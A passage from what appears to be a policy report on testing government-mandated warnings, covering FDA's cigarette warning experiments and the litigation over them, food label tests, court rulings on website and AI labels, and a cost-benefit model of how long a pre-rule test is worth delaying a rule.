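| Gain in correct beliefs about the harm, about 17 days later | 7 of 11 |
| Seen as fact, not opinion | 0 of 11 (7 did significantly worse) |

The two measures used to decide which warnings passed are weak evidence of understanding because, like the ratings of the bank notices, they record only what people said. The belief questions are more convincing because they compare participants' beliefs before and after seeing the warning. Most warnings passed this harder test after two brief viewings, although some of the gains had faded by the last session.

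FDA estimated that a daily smoker could see the warnings more than 5,100 times a year. That might strengthen the beliefs or make the new warnings as easy to ignore as the old ones. FDA was not worried by the low ratings for factualness, because most participants still considered every warning factual and, it argued, people often doubt information they have not heard before.

Tobacco companies and other critics objected that because the new warnings differed from the old ones in text, picture, size and position, the results could not show what the pictures added. The same objection applied to the 2010 experiment. FDA answered by citing other research on picture warnings. Including a group that saw the new text at the new size without a picture would have answered the objection more directly.

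The new aim held up in court in March 2024, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied the lenient test and ruled that the warnings were consistent with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. FDA had also argued that its experiments would satisfy the intermediate test because they measured what the rule was supposed to improve.

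The change made it harder to estimate what the rule was worth. FDA put the cost at $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, depending on the discount rate, and described the benefits without quantifying them. It calculated that the rule would break even if the information was worth about one cent per pack. Someone who thinks most smokers would gain nothing from learning about cataracts can dispute that the information is worth that much, and the experiments don't settle the question.

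### Why the tested rule is still on hold

Two courts have since blocked the 2020 rule for reasons other than free speech. In *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Judge Lisa Godbey Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia accepted FDA's measures of understanding and its choice of warnings. She still canceled the rule because FDA had withheld the raw data from its studies during the public comment period, though it had published hundreds of pages of study reports.

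The tobacco companies obtained the data during the lawsuit and found that one of the old warnings, "Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide", had scored higher than four of the new ones on whether the information was new. On self-reported learning, it did about as well as the new warnings. These results didn't show in FDA's analysis because it compared each new warning with the average of the four old ones. Wood acknowledged that the data might not have changed FDA's decision, but she could not rule out that comments on it would have changed the process. A regulator can easily avoid this defeat by publishing anonymized data along with the draft rule.

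The FDA has appealed. In April 2026, Philip Morris asked the appeals court to uphold Wood's decision (Caulder, 2026, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*).

The other obstacle is the number of warnings. In January 2025, a Texas judge postponed the rule, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement in August 2026. Congress had listed nine warnings and FDA required eleven, only two of them from Congress's list. Willett wrote that the power to "adjust" the text probably does not include the power to add warnings. Wood had reached the opposite conclusion about the same statute. There is no final judgment in the case yet.

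FDA's experiments gave it good reason to replace what Congress wrote, but Congress had fixed the list before FDA ran them. Lawmakers who want an agency to test a notice should therefore explicitly authorize it to act on the results, including by changing the number of versions.

FDA's modest aim had helped it on free speech but counted against it on the question of delay. Willett reasoned that postponing the rule would do little harm, because FDA wanted to inform people "in the abstract" and had not promised any change in behavior. A regulator who says an AI label is only meant to inform people could face the same argument when a company asks a court for a delay.

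FDA spent the first three of the seventeen years writing a rule and losing the case over it. Another seven passed before it published the new proposal in August 2019, and most of the time since then has gone to lawsuits. Participants in the largest of the later experiments finished within about three weeks. Focus groups, new pictures and questionnaire approval all take time, but the Massachusetts judge did not accept that they justified such a long wait.

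### Food labels, websites and AI

FDA's work on nutrition labels for the front of food packages went more smoothly. In 2023, it tested several designs in an experiment with nearly 10,000 adults. People identified healthier products best with a black-and-white box that rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high and gives the share of the recommended daily limit for each. In January 2025, FDA proposed requiring that design on most packaged foods.

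Identifying the healthier product is a task with a right answer, so it gives better evidence of understanding than asking participants whether a warning was informative. The task also matched the purpose of the proposed rule from the start. Neither experiment measured what people went on to buy, and a shopper who can identify the healthier cereal may still buy the other one.

Courts have begun to rule on warnings and labels for websites, social media and AI. In March 2024, two weeks before it upheld the cigarette warnings, the Fifth Circuit blocked health warnings that Texas had required on pornographic websites. It found the claims about pornography's effects too contentious for the lenient test. That October, a federal judge in California blocked a law on election deepfakes that required a label even on parody. The required type was so large that the label would have filled the screen of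 the video at issue. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law on free-speech grounds. It would have required social media platforms to show minors health messages after an hour of use or late at night.

The Texas and California rulings were based largely on what the message claimed and how much space it took up. Evidence that people understood the message would not have answered either objection, though testing smaller labels might have led California to write a more defensible rule. The 2012 cigarette ruling is the clearest example of a warning that failed in court because the government could not show that it worked.

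### How long a delay is worth accepting

Suppose a draft rule would bring a benefit of B each year. A test has a probability p of finding a better version, which would bring an extra G each year. The test costs C and delays the rule by d years. New technology or a new law makes the rule irrelevant T years from today.

Adopting the draft now brings a total benefit of BT. Testing first brings an average of (B + pG)(T − d) − C. The second figure is larger when

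pG(T − d) > dB + C

Testing a proposed rule first is worth the time if the expected gain from a better version, over the years it applies, exceeds the benefit lost while waiting plus the cost of the test.

Take B = 10, G = 4, p = 0.5, T = 5 and C = 1, with the amounts in millions of dollars. A delay of half a year pays, because the gain is 9 and the loss is 6. A delay of two years does not, because the gain is 6 and the loss is 21. The break-even delay is (pGT − C) ÷ (pG + B), which is 0.75 years, or nine months. Other assumptions change it considerably:

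| Situation | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| The example above | 9 months |
| The technology changes quickly, so the rule matters for only 2 years | 3 months |
| The rule lasts 40 years | 6 years 7 months |
| One chance in five that the draft does 10 of harm a year instead of 10 of good | 1 year 9 months |
| Courts uphold an untested rule half the time and a tested rule 80% of the time | 2 years 3 months |

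The second row suggests that notices for a product that changes quickly need quick tests. If a regulator spends a year testing a label for today's chat windows, most people may be talking to their chatbots aloud by the time the test ends. This is a reason to test features likely to outlast the product, such as whether a notice comes before or during a conversation.

The row on harmful drafts assumes that the test always detects the harm and that the regulator then drops the rule. AI labels could cause such harm through the implied authenticity effect. If officials already expect a draft to do more harm than good, B is negative and each month of delay is beneficial.

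The last row assumes that judges treat tested rules more favorably. The cigarette cases offer some support, since the FDA lost on free speech grounds in 2012 and won on them in 2024 after new experiments. But the agency had also chosen a different aim and different pictures, and two other legal defects still stopped the tested rule.

A test that runs while officials are drafting the rule causes no delay, so d is zero and the test is worth running whenever pGT exceeds C. In the example, pGT is 10 and C is 1. The European Commission tested its AI icons this way.

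Nobody knows p and G in advance, but earlier tests give a rough idea of them. Ten of FDA's 15 new cigarette warnings did better than the ones Congress had written, and the new mortgage forms did much better than the old ones. Experiments on AI labels have generally found smaller differences between wordings. A regulator choosing between two short sentences should therefore assume a small G and accept only a short delay.

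The regulator could also adopt the draft at once and run the half-year test while the rule is in force. The public would get the draft's benefit from the first day, but companies would have to rebuild their notices if the test found a better version. Suppose rebuilding costs 4. If lawmakers always acted on the result, the public would be 6 better off than if the draft were adopted and never tested, compared with 3 for testing first. If they acted only a third of the time, the gain from adopting first would fall to about 1.3. Adopting first is better than testing first only if the chance that lawmakers will act is above 57%.

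The cigarette warnings are a reason to doubt that they will. The ones Congress wrote in 1984 are still on American packs, although the FDA considers them practically invisible.
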